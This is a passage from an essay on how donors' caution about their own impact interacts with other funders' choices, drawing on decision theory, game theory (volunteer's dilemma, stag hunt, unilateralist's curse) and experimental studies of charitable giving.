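The argument depends on the condition about wealth. The condition holds for some people with exponential utility, whose caution towards a given gamble never changes with wealth. Suppose someone's utility from a total of *w* units of good in the world is 1 − e^(−*w*/100), and she values a single long shot at 0.87 units. She then values 1,000 independent long shots at about 870 units, so she prefers 1,000 safe grants. The condition doesn't hold for someone whose utility is the square root of the total. Her caution fades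 as the background grows, so she can consistently want the group to fund a thousand long shots.

Large numbers alone therefore can't show that everyone who is cautious about the total should favour the long shots. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes a related point about an official who can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving all or none. If officials faced this choice 100 times, with independent results, Zhao puts the chance that always gambling would save fewer people at 2.8%, though that figure includes ties, and without them the chance is 1.8%. He accepts that such a small chance may not persuade cautious people, because they give extra weight to bad outcomes.

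Zhao still thinks that everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer a policy of maximising expected value over a long enough series of decisions, and that their individual choices should follow that policy. He includes decisions that people face collectively as well as those one person faces over a lifetime. But a donor who cares about the difference she herself makes can object to the collective version. Other donors' successes improve the overall result without adding to the difference she makes, so she has no reason of her own to follow the policy that is best for the group.

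Samuelson also distinguished adding risks from dividing them. A thousand independent long shots are together a bigger risk in absolute terms than one, with a standard deviation of 630 units compared with 20. They look safer only because their average total grows faster than the standard deviation. An insurer's shareholders are protected mainly because each holds a small part of the total risk.

Arrow and Lind (1970), in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, applied the idea of dividing a risk among many people to government projects. Suppose a public project has an even chance of gaining $3 million or losing $1 million, and a million taxpayers share the result equally. Each gains $3 or loses $1, which hardly anyone would worry about. With ten times as many taxpayers, each one's stake is a tenth as large, but the amount each would pay to avoid the risk is about a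 hundredth as large, so the total they would pay falls to about a tenth. Arrow and Lind concluded that a government can judge such a project by its expected value alone, even if every taxpayer is risk-averse.

Their result also requires the project's success to be independent of how taxpayers are otherwise doing. A project that pays off mainly in good times is worth less to cautious people than its average payoff, and one that pays off in a recession is worth more. Dividing the risk also can't help when everyone bears the whole of it, as they would if humanity went extinct.

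Arrow and Lind's taxpayers can share the project's risk because each wants only his own share of the money. A donor who wants to make a difference herself can't pass most of that risk to other people unless she is content with a share of what the group achieves, as in a pool.

### Judging each gamble separately

The donors' choices also resemble a mistake that people make with their own money. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, study people who face several gambles and judge each one separately, although what they will end up with is the sum. Their starting point is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. In the version Rabin and Weizsäcker used, people make two choices at once, and the gambles are independent:

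- A: gain £2.40 for certain, or B: a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- C: lose £7.50 for certain, or D: a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people choose A and D, because they prefer certainty when facing gains and prefer to gamble when facing losses. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is the same gamble with 10p added to each outcome.

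Rabin and Weizsäcker ran this experiment in a laboratory at University College London with 190 people, mostly students, split among four versions. When 53 participants made the two choices separately for real money, 28% chose A and D. When another 45 chose among the four possible combinations, with the results added up for them, nobody chose A and D. Among 48 others who made the two choices separately with hypothetical amounts 100 times as large, 54% chose A and D.

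Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using hypothetical sums of up to a few thousand dollars. In the dollar version of the same problem, 66% chose the dominated combination when they saw two separate choices, and 6% when they saw the combinations. In another problem, 29% still chose the dominated combination after the results had been added up for them, which Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for. Using a statistical model that assumes everyone has the same attitude to risk, they estimate that people judged the gambles separately in about 89% of cases.

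The theorem in the paper shows that anyone who judges gambles separately, and whose caution isn't constant in the way exponential utility requires, will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent choices. This includes people who don't gamble when they stand to lose. The proof uses the risk premium, the amount of average gain that a person would give up to avoid a gamble. If adding the same sum to all of a gamble's outcomes changes her premium, someone can offer her one choice in which she pays a lot for certainty and another in which she refuses to pay a little. Reversing both choices would leave her with the same risk and more money.

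### From one person to several donors

Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem is about one person, but the same mathematics applies if each choice belongs to a different donor and the good they do adds up. Suppose Asha and Ben each maximize the expected square root of the difference they make. Asha can do 1.1 units of good for certain or take an even chance of doing 0 or 4. She values the gamble the same as 1 certain unit, so she takes the 1.1. Ben can do 13.9 units for certain or take an even chance of doing 12 or 16. He values the gamble the same as about 13.93 certain units, so he takes it.

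| | What they choose | If both chose the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1.1 | 0 or 4 |
| Ben | 12 or 16 | 13.9 |
| Total | 13.1 or 17.1 | 13.9 or 17.9 |

Each total has a 50% chance. With the opposite choices, each total would be 0.8 units higher and the chances would be the same, even though the gambles are independent and the background is certain. The opposite choices are stochastically dominant but not statewise dominant, because Ben might have won his gamble in a case where Asha would have lost hers. The result falls short of what Greaves and colleagues call strong collective defeat, but the pair's actual choices are still worse by any standard based only on the chances of reaching each total.

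A person with exponential utility never chooses a dominated combination of independent gambles, because her attitude to each gamble is the same whatever the others yield. For a group of donors to be sure of avoiding dominated combinations in the same way, its members must all have exponential utility and be equally cautious. If one donor will pay more than another to avoid the same gamble, their combined choices can be dominated even if both have exponential utility.

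Drawing on a theorem about betting by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, Rabin and Weizsäcker note that anyone who judges gambles separately and isn't neutral about risk will make a dominated combination of choices in some series of correlated gambles. Rio and Renzo are in the same position, except that the choices are split between two people.

These results show that bad combinations exist, but not that donors often face them. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they don't address how common such situations are. In the running example, where all 1,000 donors face the same choice and their long shots are independent, the safe grants are undominated unless the background is uncertain enough.

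The judgment that the chooser has made an error doesn't apply to Asha and Ben as easily as the mathematics does. Rabin and Weizsäcker call it an error to judge one's own gambles separately, with good reason, because all the money goes to the same person and almost nobody chose A and D after seeing the totals. Asha and Ben could see their totals and still keep their choices. If Asha switched, she would exchange 1.1 units for a gamble that she values at 1, and any extra good would come from Ben's grant. She has made an error only if she wanted the total to be as good as possible.

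## How the best grant depends on what other funders do

Asha's grant does the same amount of good whatever Ben chooses, because the effects of their two grants add up. But real grants often interact. If a clinic needs one X-ray machine, the second donor to buy one achieves little. If a new building costs $2 million, a donor who gives $1 million may achieve nothing unless somebody else gives the rest. So a donor who doesn't know what other funders will do can't be sure how much difference her grant will make, even if she is certain that the project would work.

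### A project that needs one funder

Suppose Asha and Ben can each make one grant. A project will do 10 units of good whether one or both of them fund it. Each also has a safe alternative, which does 4 units whatever the other chooses. They have to decide at the same time, without talking.

Asha adds 10 units by funding the project if Ben doesn't fund it, and nothing if he does. If the chance that Ben funds it is *q*, her grant adds 10(1 − *q*) units on average, so a risk-neutral donor prefers the project to the safe grant as long as *q* is below 60%. If Asha instead values her impact at the square root of the units she adds, the project scores 3.16(1 − *q*) on average and the safe grant scores 2, so she funds the project only if *q* is below about 37%.

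Caution about the total has the opposite effect, because funding the project rules out the worst result. The total is 14 if exactly one donor funds the project, 10 if both do and 8 if neither does. If there is no other good in the world, a donor who maximizes the expected square root of the total funds the project as long as *q* is below about 61%.

If neither donor has more reason than the other to pay, they may reach an equilibrium where each funds the project with the same probability. That probability must leave the other donor indifferent, so it equals the threshold just worked out. Neutral donors each fund the project 60% of the time, so neither funds it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The same calculation works for larger groups.

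| | Chance nobody funds it, two potential funders | Chance nobody funds it, ten potential funders |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral donors | 16% | 36% |
| Donors cautious about their own difference | 40% | 60% |

The project is less likely to happen when it has more potential funders, because each has more reason to think somebody else will pay. *Making a Difference* (Prendergast, 2019) finds that the number of gifts can fall too. In the neutral case, two potential funders make 1.2 gifts to the project on average, while ten make 0.97. A charity that relies on such donors may therefore do better with a project that interests only a few people.

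Caution does less harm than these figures suggest, because cautious donors also duplicate each other less often. Two neutral donors do 11.6 units of good on average, and two cautious ones do about 11.1. Either pair would have done 14 for certain if they had agreed that one donor would fund the project and the other would make the safe grant, so most of the cautious pair's shortfall comes from the lack of an agreement.

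Game theorists call a situation like this a volunteer's dilemma. In the textbook version, volunteering is a chore that everyone hopes to leave to someone else. Donors can face that version too. *Philanthropic coordination*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who have the same favourite charity but different second choices. Each gives to her second choice, expecting the other to fund the favourite, so the favourite gets nothing. Asha and Ben, by contrast, would each be glad to be the one who funds the project, since that means making a difference of 10 instead of 4. Only the fear of wasting their money holds them back.

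An agreement removes the problem for both types of donor. Once Ben has promised to make the safe grant, Asha is sure of adding 10 units by funding the project, and Ben would add nothing by joining her. Neither wants to switch, however cautious they are. So this is not strong collective defeat of goodness, because Asha and Ben only need to agree on who makes which grant, whereas even a contract could not solve Rio and Renzo's problem. Asha and Ben may still argue about who funds the project, but only if they care which of them makes the bigger difference.

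### A project that needs both funders

Now suppose that the project does 10 units of good if both donors fund it and nothing if only one does. The safe alternative does 2 units. If Asha thinks there is a chance *q* that Ben will fund the project, joining him adds 10*q* units on average, so a neutral donor needs *q* to be above 20%. With the square root, the project scores 3.16*q* and the safe grant 1.41, so a cautious donor needs about 45%. (A donor who takes the square root of the total, with no other good in the world, needs about 25%.)

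The game has two equilibria, one in which both donors fund the project and one in which both make the safe grant. This kind of game is known as a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all help, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Asha's caution also gives Ben less reason to expect her to join, if he knows that she needs to be 45% confident that he will. When the safe grant does 3 units, a neutral donor needs to be 30% confident that the other will join, and a cautious donor 55%. Two donors who each see a 50% chance of the other joining will therefore fund the project if they are neutral, but not if they are cautious.

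If both donors choose the safe option, each makes a difference of 2 when each could have made a difference of 10. Both do worse by their own standard, so this is a true case of collective self-defeat, unlike Rio and Renzo's.

The more donors a project needs, the more confident each must be that any given one of the others will contribute. Suppose ten donors must all contribute to a project that does 50 units of good, and each could instead do 2 units for certain on their own. A risk-neutral donor needs a 4% chance that the other nine all join. If the others decide independently, each must be about 70% likely to join. A cautious donor needs a 20% chance that all nine join, which requires each to be about 84% likely to do so.

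Such failures don't require an unusual attitude to risk. Mark Budolfson gives an extreme case in a collection edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*. A thousand people in separate booths must each choose A or B. If all choose A, each gets 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each gets 100. If their choices differ, those who chose A get 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Even a risk-neutral person should choose B only if she is more than 99.9% sure that all the others will. Budolfson argues that everyone is required to choose A, although everyone would do better if they all chose B. He concludes, against Parfit, that morality can be directly collectively self-defeating.

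That conclusion is controversial, since nobody would have a reason to leave the better result if everyone expected it. But the example shows that a bad result in a game of trust is weak evidence that something is wrong with the players' preferences. Asha's caution makes the failure more likely but is only part of its cause, whereas caution was the whole cause for Rio and Renzo.

### Conditional pledges

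Asha and Ben don't need to trust each other if they can make conditional pledges. Suppose Asha signs a document that commits her money to the project if Ben signs too, and otherwise releases it for the safe grant. If Ben doesn't sign, she makes a difference of 2, just as she would have without the pledge. If he does sign, her signature brings the total to 10. Without it, his money would have gone to the safe grant and done 2 units of good, so she makes a difference of 8.

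Signing is therefore never worse for her than making the safe grant, and it is better if Ben signs. This means signing statewise dominates the safe grant in terms of the difference she makes, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The same is true for Ben, so both sign and the project gets its money.

In practice, a safe grant may do less good if a pledge makes the donor wait for an answer before giving. If waiting reduces each safe grant from 2 units to 1.5, a neutral donor signs if she thinks there is at least a 7% chance that the other will, and a cautious one needs about 11%, still far below the 20% and 45% they needed before. The donors also need some way to enforce the pledge, or enough reputation at stake to deter them from breaking it.

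The matching pledge doesn't work for a project that needs only one funder. If Asha and Ben each promise to pay only if the other doesn't, they haven't settled who will pay. They need to decide in a set order or agree on a rule for who pays.

### Dividing the credit

The differences that individual donors make can add up to more or less than what they achieve together. If both donors fund the project that needs one funder, neither makes any difference, because the other's grant would have been enough. If both fund the project that needs two, each makes a difference of 10, because nothing would have happened without her grant, but the project does only 10 units of good.

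Shapley values avoid this by dividing the total among the donors. To calculate them, we imagine the donors arriving one at a time, credit each with what she adds, and average over every possible order. The first donor to arrive adds all 10 if the project needs one funder, and the second adds all 10 if it needs two. Each donor comes first in half the orders, so her average is 5 in both cases.

| If both fund the project | Total good | Difference each makes | Shapley value for each |
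|---|---|---|---|
| It needs one funder | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| It needs both funders | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Dividing the credit this way seems fair, but it can lead donors to choose grants badly. Suppose Asha and Ben each try to maximise their own Shapley value when the project needs only one funder. Each gets 5 for funding the project if the other does too, 10 for funding it alone, and 4 for making the safe grant. So both always fund the project, whether or not they are averse to risk, and do 10 units of good when they could have done 14 if one of them had made the safe grant. Both funding the project is the only equilibrium, and another combination of grants is certain to be better, so this case meets the definition of strong collective defeat of goodness.

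When the project needs both funders, Shapley values make donors too reluctant to fund it. Asha's Shapley value from funding it is 5 if Ben joins and 0 if he doesn't, so a neutral Asha needs to be 40% confident that he will join, and a cautious Asha about 63%. If she is neutral and her confidence is between 20% and 40%, using Shapley values leads her to turn down a grant that would raise the expected total.

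Shapley values do help donors avoid one common mistake, which is staying in a joint project when their separate grants would do more good in total. Suppose each safe grant does 6 units of good, so two of them do 12, while the joint project does 10. If Asha expects Ben to fund the project, she makes a difference of 10 by joining him and only 6 by going elsewhere. Ben reasons the same way about Asha, so both may stay. Each donor's Shapley value from the project is 5, which is less than the 6 from a safe grant and suggests that both should leave. A donor deciding alone, with fixed expectations about everyone else, should still go by the difference she makes. Donors who can plan together don't need either measure, because they can compare the totals and choose the best combination.

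### When other people's gifts get in the way

Duncan (2004), in *A theory of impact philanthropy*, models "impact philanthropists", who want to make a difference personally and whose satisfaction can fall when others contribute. According to Greaves and colleagues, Duncan observes that an impact philanthropist can't enjoy saving children who save themselves, and distinguishes such donors from those who want good outcomes and those who simply enjoy giving.

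Duncan also concludes that cooperation between impact philanthropists can reduce the total they give. To see how this could happen, suppose a charity does 10 units of good with the first $1,000 it receives, 6 with the second, 3 with the third and 1 with the fourth. If Asha and Ben each give $2,000, the charity does 20 units of good. Without Asha's gift it would have done 16, so she makes a difference of 4, and so does Ben. If they agree to give only $1,000 each, each makes a difference of 6. Both are better off by their own measure, but the charity does only 16 units of good.

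Whether agreements help depends on what the donors want. An agreement about who funds a project can prevent waste, but donors who each want to make a big difference can also use one to leave more of the problem for themselves to solve.

Duncan's model also predicts a conflict between charities and their donors, because a charity prefers to spread a gift over many things while the donor prefers to direct it to one.

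Charities may adapt to such donors in harmful ways. A sensible charity does its most valuable work first, but a donor who knows this will expect her gift to pay for something less important. In Prendergast's model, a charity that can commit to an order of work may therefore put off some of its best projects, so that donors see that these projects depend on their gifts. The more strongly donations respond to this, the more the charity does it, and in the limit its most valuable projects get done only half the time. A charity may also prefer not to find out which of its clients need help most, because donors who know that it has already served the neediest will give less. All this can happen even if donors aren't averse to risk, as long as they care about what their own gift adds.

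### The giver's dilemma

So far Asha and Ben have had to decide at the same time. If they can wait instead, each may try to outlast the other. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a 2014 post by GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, describes this problem. Two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she can give her money to something else, and Bob can do the same if he learns that she plans to. Each therefore has an incentive to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell prefers that they be honest about their plans and each pay half of the gap.

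The post treats this mainly as a problem of fairness between donors who each trust their own judgement. In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that if Alice and Bob shared values, one could fill the gap and the other could fund whatever they both thought was next best. Asha and Ben needed this agreement, which doesn't require them to pay equal shares.

Good Ventures, a foundation that GiveWell advised, expected to give slightly more to GiveWell's recommended charities that year than all individual donors combined. If the foundation had waited until everyone else had given, it could have brought each charity to exactly GiveWell's target. But then an individual's choice between those charities would have had no effect, because the foundation would have offset it. So Good Ventures announced its grants before the main giving season. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates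 on how much each charity had raised, and planned to tell donors only when a charity seemed sure to raise as much as it could use well.

In another case, a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell thought the charity could use at most $6.3 million well, while the donor put the figure at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift into account, it would have steered other donors elsewhere and the charity would have raised about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million. In effect, half of the donor's $1 million added to the charity's income, and the other half freed other donors' money for other uses.

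Donors call this offsetting "funging", from "fungible". GiveWell discussed it with the economist S. Nageeb Ali two years later (*A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, 2016). He expected that if Good Ventures filled whatever gaps remained, individuals would eventually realise that their gifts didn't matter, though this might take a couple of years. He thought it defensible for the foundation to pay a fixed share instead and leave the rest to others, which GiveWell calls splitting. The notes also describe a compromise in which the foundation pays half of the gap, waits, and then fills part of what is left.

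Suppose the gap is $10 million and individuals give $2 million. The three rules then work out as follows.

| What the foundation does | The charity receives | What another $1 from an individual adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fills whatever is left | $10 million | $0 |
| Pays half of the gap and stops | $7 million | $1 |
| Pays half, then fills half of what is left | $8.5 million | $0.50 |

A rule that makes individual gifts count risks leaving a good charity short of money. Hoffman argues in *GiveWell*, a critical case study of the organisation, that the principled case for splitting makes sense only if effective altruists are very bad at cooperating. He thinks nobody has seriously tested whether they are. If individual donors cared only about the total and trusted the foundation's judgement, they could let it fill the gaps and give their own money elsewhere. Splitting is more useful when they disagree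 with the foundation or want to be sure their own money counts.

Funging also changes what counts as a safe grant. We measure the difference a donor makes by holding other people's choices fixed, but if a foundation reacts to her gift, we hold fixed its plan for responding, not the size of its grant. Suppose Asha makes the safe grant from the running example, and a foundation would have made the same grant if she hadn't. The foundation now spends that money on a long shot instead. The bednets get delivered either way, so Asha has added a 1% chance of 200 units, which she values at 0.14, even though her own money paid for bednets. To be confident of making a difference, she needs to find a grant that no larger funder would make, or one where the larger funder would move its money to another safe grant.

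### Whether doing the most good can itself backfire

These failures come from poor coordination or from donors wanting to make a difference themselves. Temkin (2019), in *Being Good In A World Of Need*, suggests that efforts to help the needy might also involve an Each-We Dilemma. That would be more troubling, because everyone in such a dilemma is already doing what is morally best.

As Clark and Pummer explain, Temkin relies on the principle that it is generally better for a vast number of people each to bear a small extra burden than for a few to bear a large one, even if the small burdens add up to more. In his example, Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in with it on, the battery will slightly pollute the water that a million people drink.

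In Clark and Pummer's numbers, brain damage is a burden of 10,000 to the child, and the pollution is a burden of 1 to each of a million people. By Temkin's principle, Uhuru produces the better outcome by diving straight in. But suppose 30,000 people each face the same choice with a different child. If they all dive straight in, a million people each bear a burden of 30,000. If they all stop to take off their watches, 30,000 children each bear a burden of 10,000. The second outcome is plainly better, even though each rescuer does the most good she can by diving straight in.

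Phoning each other wouldn't help the rescuers. By this principle, Uhuru still does more good if she keeps her watch on, however many of the others have agreed to take theirs off.

Clark and Pummer reply that Temkin's principle conflicts with an attractive idea of impartiality, on which it doesn't matter who in particular is well or badly off. Imagine ten people whose levels of well-being run from 1 to 10. In another outcome, the first nine each gain 2 and the tenth falls from 10 to 2. The levels now run from 2 to 11, so every position in the ranking, from worst off to best off, is 1 higher than before. An impartial judge should prefer this outcome. Temkin's principle favours the original, because it counts the tenth person's loss of 8 as a large burden and the others' missed gains of 2 as small ones.

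They also argue that the principle conflicts with the standard view that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on what it is compared with. If that view is right and there are finitely many outcomes, Temkin's dilemma cannot arise, by much the same proof that shows donors who share an expected value are protected.

Temkin rejects the standard view, so the proof alone won't persuade him. But anyone who adds up the burdens can see the problem in the single case, where Uhuru keeps her watch on and spares one child a burden of 10,000 but imposes burdens totalling 1,000,000. Clark and Pummer suggest that people approve of her diving in for other reasons, such as feeling drawn to an emergency in front of them and tending to ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people. If Clark and Pummer are right, the lesson for donors is to count small side effects on many people, which donors could do while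 still trying to do the most good.

### Too many funders for a bad project

Donors who share exactly the same goals can also back too many harmful projects, because they make mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who could each start the same initiative alone. Each wants to start it only if it is good for the world, but their estimates of its value contain random errors. If the initiative is harmful, it still goes ahead when at least one person is optimistic enough, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

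In the paper's model, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If an initiative has a true value of −1, any one person has a 16% chance of thinking it good. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody has to be biased or selfish for this to happen. Extra funders had the opposite effect in the volunteer's dilemma, where they made a project less likely to get money because everyone knew it was good and feared duplicating it. In this model, everyone funds whatever looks good to them.

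A funder can correct for this without talking to anyone. Her decision matters only if nobody else would fund the project, so she should ask how good it is likely to be if everyone else has looked at it and said no. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when projects' true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two funders, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. In the two-funder case, an estimate of 0.54 on its own implies an average value of 0.27, but the other funder's refusal lowers that to zero.

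If funders can't work this out, they can agree to follow a rule. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers letting the tallest person decide. That would remove the bias towards action, since the number of other optimists would no longer matter, but nobody would accept it. More realistically, the paper suggests deferring to laws, customs or institutions that already discourage people from acting alone. Group members can keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them.

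The same paper's reasoning applies in reverse when a project needs every funder, because one pessimist can then stop a good project. A project with a true value of 1 that needs all four funders goes ahead only about half the time. A conditional pledge protects funders from giving when the others don't, but it doesn't protect them from one another's errors in judging the project.

A donor's caution about her own impact gives her some protection against the curse. If a project might do harm, she won't fund it unless her estimate of its value is somewhat above zero. Suppose four funders all require an estimate of at least 0.5. The chance that at least one of them funds the harmful project falls from 50% to 24%. A good project with a value of 1 still has a 99% chance of being funded if it needs only one of them. But if it needs all four, its chance falls from 50% to 23%.

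So this caution can do some good where any one funder can act alone, and does most harm where funders have to act together. It is still a crude correction, because the right amount of caution depends on how many other funders have looked at the project, not on how much a donor dislikes failing. Habitual caution can also suppress good ideas that most people misjudge. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post critical of the argument, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity.

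## Whether donors are cautious in this way, and what it would change

The harm this caution does depends on how many donors have it. Greaves and colleagues think it is widespread, but they offer only anecdotes. It is hard to measure because a donor may pick the safe grant for other reasons. She may distrust the estimate of the long shot's impact, enjoy supporting a familiar charity, or be cautious about the total impact of all donors rather than her own. If the money is her own, she may also want an excuse to keep it.

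Surveys don't separate these motives. The NonProfit Times' *Data Shows Donors As Risk Averse As Fundraisers* reports that only 17% of 1,139 American donors surveyed in July 2025 preferred to support less tangible help, such as human rights, education or changes in the law. This doesn't show that donors are risk averse, because intangible help can be reliable and some donors may just like to picture what their money buys.

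*The effect of effectiveness* reports an experiment in which the charity Freedom from Hunger added scientific evidence of its impact to some of its fundraising letters. On average the evidence had no effect on giving, although it should have encouraged giving if the fear of achieving nothing was holding most donors back. People who had given large sums before gave more, while people who had given small sums became less likely to give.

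### Donors who split their gifts

*Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving* reports a more direct test, in which Null recruited 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California. Each member divided $100 of research money between their club and three development charities with similar missions. Null promised to match gifts to the charities, and asked members to divide their gift among the three at various matching rates. At each session, one randomly chosen decision by one member was carried out with real money.

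When every charity had the same matching rate, 70% of the donors gave to all three. When the rates differed, a donor who wanted the charities to receive as much as possible would have given everything to the one with the highest rate. Only 14 donors consistently did so among the charities they supported. Apart from 44 people who never changed their gifts, the donors missed out on matching funds worth almost a quarter of what they gave.

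One explanation for the costly splitting is warm glow, the pleasure of giving itself, which a donor may feel again with each charity she supports. In Duncan's model, by contrast, a donor's satisfaction depends on what her gift achieves. The other explanation is risk aversion. To tell them apart, Null introduced a 20% chance, independent for each charity, that the matching funds would not arrive. Cautious donors should respond by spreading their gifts more evenly, or by accepting a lower matching rate in return for a guarantee. On this basis, Null attributed the splitting to warm glow in 60 donors and found signs of risk aversion in 29. With 191 further participants from a university subject pool, warm glow accounted for slightly more than half. In the published version, Null (2011) is more guarded and calls the evidence for both motives "suggestive".

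These tests don't show which risk the 29 cautious donors minded. When matching rates are equal, spreading a gift doesn't reduce the expected amount the charities receive, so even the slightest caution about the total is a reason to spread it. When rates are unequal, spreading does reduce that amount. Caution about the total could hardly justify the reduction, because such small gifts make almost no difference to world poverty. Nineteen donors gave up a higher rate to spread their gifts when the risk appeared, but others concentrated their gifts in response to the same risk, so some of these changes may have been noise.

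Seven of the 14 donors who had given everything to the charity with the highest rate spread their gifts once the matching funds became risky. This is the cleanest evidence of caution because warm glow hadn't led these donors to split their gifts before, they couldn't keep the money, and they had no estimate to distrust, since dice decided the outcome.

But if they were cautious about their own difference, they were extremely cautious. Suppose a donor has $60 to give, and two charities have matching rates of $1.50 and $1 per dollar. If she gives everything to the first, it has an 80% chance of receiving $150 and otherwise receives $60. Moving $10 to the second charity lowers the average total by $4. A donor who valued her difference in proportion to its square root, or even its logarithm, would still give everything to the first. Some of the seven may have been in the habit of dividing things,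 or have answered carelessly. Since they had given everything to one charity, any change they made would have looked like caution.

Many donors in the experiment didn't seem to care much about their impact. They could spend $5 of their gift to learn which charity had a matching rate of $3 instead of $1.50. For 140 of them, buying this information would have increased what the charities received, with no risk, but 59% declined. When Null offered 137 participants a similar choice for their own profit, 40% also declined, so confusion probably explains part of the result.

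### Risk as an excuse

Donors who can keep the money have another reason to object to risk. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, asked 100 Stanford undergraduates how large a donation to the American Red Cross they valued as much as $10 for themselves. The students then valued lotteries that had some chance of paying one of those two amounts and otherwise paid nothing.

In some choices, both options paid the Red Cross. When one of them carried a 50% risk of paying nothing, participants valued that payment about 50% less, as a risk-neutral person would. A donor who valued the difference she made at its square root would have valued the payment 75% less. Participants treated risks to their own payments in almost the same way as risks to the Red Cross's.

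In other choices, they weighed a risky payment to the Red Cross against a certain payment to themselves. The same 50% risk now made them value the charity's payment 60% less. Even a 5% risk made them value it 32% less, compared with 8% when their own money wasn't at stake. When the risk was to their own payment and the charity's was certain, they were less cautious than before. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, points out that no stable attitude to risk fits this pattern. In Ridout's model, people choose what they really want from the options that a good and reasonable person might choose. Since good people can disagree about risk, a selfish person can appeal to whichever attitude suits her. Villeval and co-authors found in an experiment that people use unclear odds as an excuse about as much as known ones.

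This kind of excuse reduces how much people give, but it doesn't explain why Rio would choose Safe, since she keeps none of the money whichever grant she makes. Ridout's model could apply to her if she had some other preference to hide. For example, a donor who prefers children's charities could say she turned down medical research because it was too risky.

Of Exley's tasks, the choices between two payments to the Red Cross are most like the choice between a safe grant and a long shot, and on average the students showed little caution in them. But the sums were small, so even a student who was cautious about the difference she makes over her whole life, or about the total, would have been nearly risk-neutral in these choices. An average can also hide a minority who are very cautious.

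### Taking risks for other people

People may also treat risks to others differently from risks to themselves. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, studied this online with 267 Americans, who chose between guaranteed payments and gambles for themselves and for a stranger. In some tasks, choosing for the stranger cost them nothing. In others, they stated how much money for themselves they would value equally to a payment or gamble for the stranger.

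The two methods gave opposite results. In the costly tasks, with gambles that had a 50% chance of paying, 45% of the participants who weren't purely selfish were more cautious for the stranger than for themselves, and 24% were less cautious. In the costless tasks, 27% of all participants were more cautious for the stranger and 60% were less cautious. Agranov and colleagues report that earlier costless experiments also had mixed results. Management students in India took more risks for others than for themselves, while participants in another study took fewer.

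Agranov and colleagues trust the costly method more because its results were more consistent and better predicted the answers to a further question. Selfish people who answered the costless questions at random don't explain the gap, since removing them hardly changed the results. But Exley's findings suggest another explanation, because participants in the costly tasks chose between a gamble for the stranger and money for themselves, and Exley's students exaggerated the risk in that kind of choice. A donor who has already set aside the money and is choosing between two grants is in a situation more like the costless tasks, where most people were less cautious for the stranger.

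Neither method can show whether people are cautious about their own impact, because the stranger's payment is also the difference the participant makes. Someone who wants to protect the stranger from a bad result, as Buchak recommends, makes the same choices as someone who wants to be sure she has helped.

### Real charities and shared losses

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, let people give money they had earned in the study to real charities, choosing between one that was very likely to achieve its aim and one whose chance of success was small and hard to quantify. They recruited 1,506 people, representative of the British population, and analysed the answers of the 1,245 who passed their checks.

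Participants' general attitudes to risk and ambiguity predicted little or nothing about which charity they chose. Further tests suggested that any effect was negligible, not merely undetected. So if donors avoid long shots, general caution is probably not the reason. They might be cautious specifically about their own impact, or distrust the vague odds, and the study doesn't separate those explanations. When participants saw only one charity, those who cared purely about the result, rather than the warm glow of giving, were more inclined to give to the long shots.

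*The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to a test of cautious people in a group. In it, 1,500 people in Spain faced a problem in which five people each have €5 in a shared safe. A thief may take everything, but the theft becomes much less likely if the group spends enough on security. Nobody knows whether the group needs to spend €5 or €10 in total, and each person decides privately how much to contribute.

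Risk-averse participants contributed less, although caution might have led them to pay more to protect their savings. They may have held back because they also expected others to contribute little. Telling participants the exact odds made no difference on average. The result is similar to what happened with the project that needed both Asha and Ben, where caution made each donor require more confidence in the other. But these participants were protecting their own money, so the experiment provides little evidence about caution over doing good.

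### A test with two donors

None of these experiments puts two donors in Rio and Renzo's position. A researcher could do so by giving each participant a choice between two payments to the same charity. Safe pays $15, and Risky pays $40 or nothing, depending on a coin toss. Each participant would choose once alone, and once after learning that a partner has chosen a Risky payment that pays $40 exactly when her own Risky payment would pay nothing.

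| What the participant cares about | Choice when alone | Choice when the partner has chosen Risky |
|---|---|---|
| The average amount the charity receives | Risky | Risky |
| Being sure how much the charity receives in total | Safe | Risky |
| Being sure of her own difference | Safe | Safe |

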